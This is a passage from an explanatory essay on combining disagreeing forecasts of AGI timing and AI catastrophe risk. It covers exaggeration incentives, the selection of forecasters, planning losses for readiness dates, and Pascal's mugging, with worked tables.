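Two AI forecasters who extend the same trend from slightly different data are like the thermometers. The fast and slow camps are more like the friends with the bill, because much of their disagreement is about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Giving the camps equal weight justifies splitting probability evenly between their forecasts, but it doesn't justify special confidence in 2040.

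Giving the two camps equal weight makes sense only if there is some reason to think they are about equally likely to be right, or if we have no idea which is better. If disagreement alone were enough, anyone could halve the probability of a well-supported claim by denying it.

### Exaggerating to move the average

If readers average the two camps' forecasts, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the concerned camp believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the sceptical camp says 0%. If the concerned camp reports its belief honestly, the average is 10%, but it can raise the average to the 20% it believes by announcing 40%.

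The sceptics can't offset an exaggerated high forecast by giving a probability below zero. If both camps believe the risk is below 50% and both exaggerate as much as they need to, the camp with the higher estimate can make the average match its own belief. With dates, the camp that expects AGI later has the advantage, because nobody can forecast that AGI will arrive before today, but that camp can name any later year. If it expects AGI in 2050 and its rivals say 2028, it can say 2072 to make the average 2050.

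Using the geometric mean of odds doesn't solve the problem. If the sceptics forecast 0.12%, the concerned camp would have to announce about 98% to get a pooled forecast of 20%, but a sceptic can still reduce the result to zero by announcing zero.

With more than two forecasts, a median protects against exaggeration better than a mean does. Suppose five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 30%. If the person at 20% says 100% instead, the mean jumps from 11% to 27%, but the median stays at 5%. Forecasters can't move the median by exaggerating in the direction they already lean from it.

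Scoring discourages exaggeration because it worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes 20% expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she announces 20% and 0.20 if she announces 40%, where lower is better. The penalty is the square of the exaggeration. But this only deters people whose forecasts will be scored while they still care about the result. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 won't be scored in time, so a forecaster who is honest about next year's benchmarks could still exaggerate about the end of the century without penalty.

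Both camps have motives to exaggerate, but that doesn't prove that either is doing so. Fisher and Severini report that Marc Andreessen, an AI investor, has accused some of the people who warn about AI of wanting regulation to protect their own companies. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent.

### Choosing the camps

A person can control the average without changing any forecast by choosing which forecasts to include. All the dates in this table come from forecasts described in earlier sections.

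| The two "camps" | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (2027) and Metaculus users (2033) | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (2027) and LEAP experts (2050) | 2038–39 |
| Metaculus users (2033) and LEAP experts (2050) | 2041–42 |
| LEAP experts (2050) and AI researchers on full automation of labour (2116) | 2083 |

The midpoints are up to 53 years apart, even though each row could pass for a reasonable compromise. They differ partly because the forecasts are for different milestones, from a superhuman AI researcher to the automation of every job.

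Medians don't protect against this kind of manipulation. If two more people who say 20% join the five forecasters above, the median rises from 5% to 20%. The best defence is to decide whose forecasts to include before seeing them, for example by surveying everyone who has published at certain conferences. Even then, the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. Scored records help a little more, because they give a reason to include or exclude someone that doesn't depend on whether her forecast is convenient.

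### Why the middle date can be the worst plan

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2060. A government loses 10 if it isn't ready when AGI arrives, and 1 for each decade it is ready early. The last column shows what happens if the loss for being ready early is 4 per decade instead.

| Ready by | Loss if AGI arrives in 2029 | Loss if AGI arrives in 2060 | Average loss | Average loss at 4 per decade |
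|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.55 | 6.2 |
| Mid-2044, the midpoint | 10 | 1.55 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 2060 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The midpoint is the worst of the three plans at either price. It is too late if AI arrives early, and it means 15 years of unnecessary readiness if AI arrives late. Being ready just after 2029 would be even worse, at about 6.5 in the lower-price case.

Preparing for 2029 is the best plan unless early readiness costs more than about 3.2 per decade, in which case waiting is better. The probabilities also matter, though perhaps less than one would think. At the original cost of 1 per decade, preparing for 2029 is best as long as the early date has at least a 24% chance. A reader who gives the fast camp 30% and one who gives it 70% should therefore choose the same plan, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

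The midpoint does best when the harm from a forecast that is too early or too late is proportional to the square of the error, as in the earlier example of AGI arriving in either 2028 or 2050.

With a full timeline instead of two dates, there is a simple rule for losses that grow steadily with each year. If a year of being late costs *a* and a year of being early costs *b*, the best date to be ready is the one by which AGI has a probability of:

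*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If being early and being late are equally bad, the best date to plan for is the median. If being late is nine times as bad, it is the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. For the invented camps used earlier to compare pooling methods, the linear pool has a median of 2038 but reaches 10% in 2028.

Compromising on how much to prepare can be much better than compromising on the date. In the expensive case, where full readiness costs 4 per decade, the average loss is 5 for waiting and 6.2 for full readiness by 2029. If basic preparation by 2029 costs only 0.5 per decade and cuts the loss from an early arrival from 10 to 3, and full readiness follows by 2060, the average loss falls to about 2.3.

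Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and ways of tracking what those systems can do, all of which are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies, such as strict safety rules in the near term or a wait-and-see approach to jobs, make sense only on one timeline. The researchers would base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, and help for workers mainly on observed effects on employment, although retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

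They also suggest signs that should make a government reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. These signs help only if someone acts on them, and policy has changed little even though AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable. If the fast camp is right, many of these preparations won't be finished in time, which is a reason to begin with the quickest ones.

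### When a small probability decides

A small chance of catastrophe can justify action because the loss would be so large. The sceptical camp puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 0.12%, which implies about ten million expected deaths.

Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100,000 units, and a policy would cut its probability by a tenth. The table shows the most the policy is worth.

| Probability of catastrophe | Worth paying up to |
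|---|---|
| Sceptical camp, 0.12% | 12 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.7% | 170 |
| Linear pool, about 10% | 1,000 |
| Concerned camp, 20% | 2,000 |

Everyone should accept a policy that costs 5 and reject one that costs 5,000. The choice of pooling rule matters only for policies that cost between 170 and 1,000. A reader can decide on a cheap policy without knowing which camp is right or how to average their forecasts.

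The obvious objection is that this reasoning lets whoever names the largest harm determine the decision. If someone claims that the loss would be a billion units instead of 100,000, because countless future generations would also never exist, the policy is worth 120,000 even at the sceptics' 0.12%. In the extreme version, known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that paying looks worthwhile however unlikely the threat is. Sarma and colleagues make the milder objection that almost any amount of spending on precautions can look justified if one points to a catastrophic enough possibility.

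One reply is that a policy's value depends on how much it changes the probability of the disaster, not on the probability itself. A government can't judge from a 20% forecast alone whether a particular action would help. The stranger gives no reason to think that paying makes the harm less likely. Someone who proposes an AI policy has to explain how it would reduce the risk, and the explanation can be wrong. Regulation might favour large companies over small ones or hold back AI tools that protect against attacks, and some of these effects could raise the risk.

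Another reply is to limit the size of the loss that counts, and to apply the same limit to every danger. For instance, a government could count only people now alive when it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This stops anyone from winning the argument by naming a bigger number, but people who care about future generations will think the limit leaves out most of what is at stake.

The objection is also much stronger against tiny probabilities than against moderate ones. The earlier comparison of answers in odds and in percentages suggests that people can't reliably tell one chance in a million from one in a billion, so a policy that depends on such numbers has a weak basis. But the median LEAP expert gives AI a 2% to 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, depending on how fast it advances by 2030. People buy insurance against much less likely events. At those probabilities,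 the harder question is whether a given policy would reduce the risk, and by how much.
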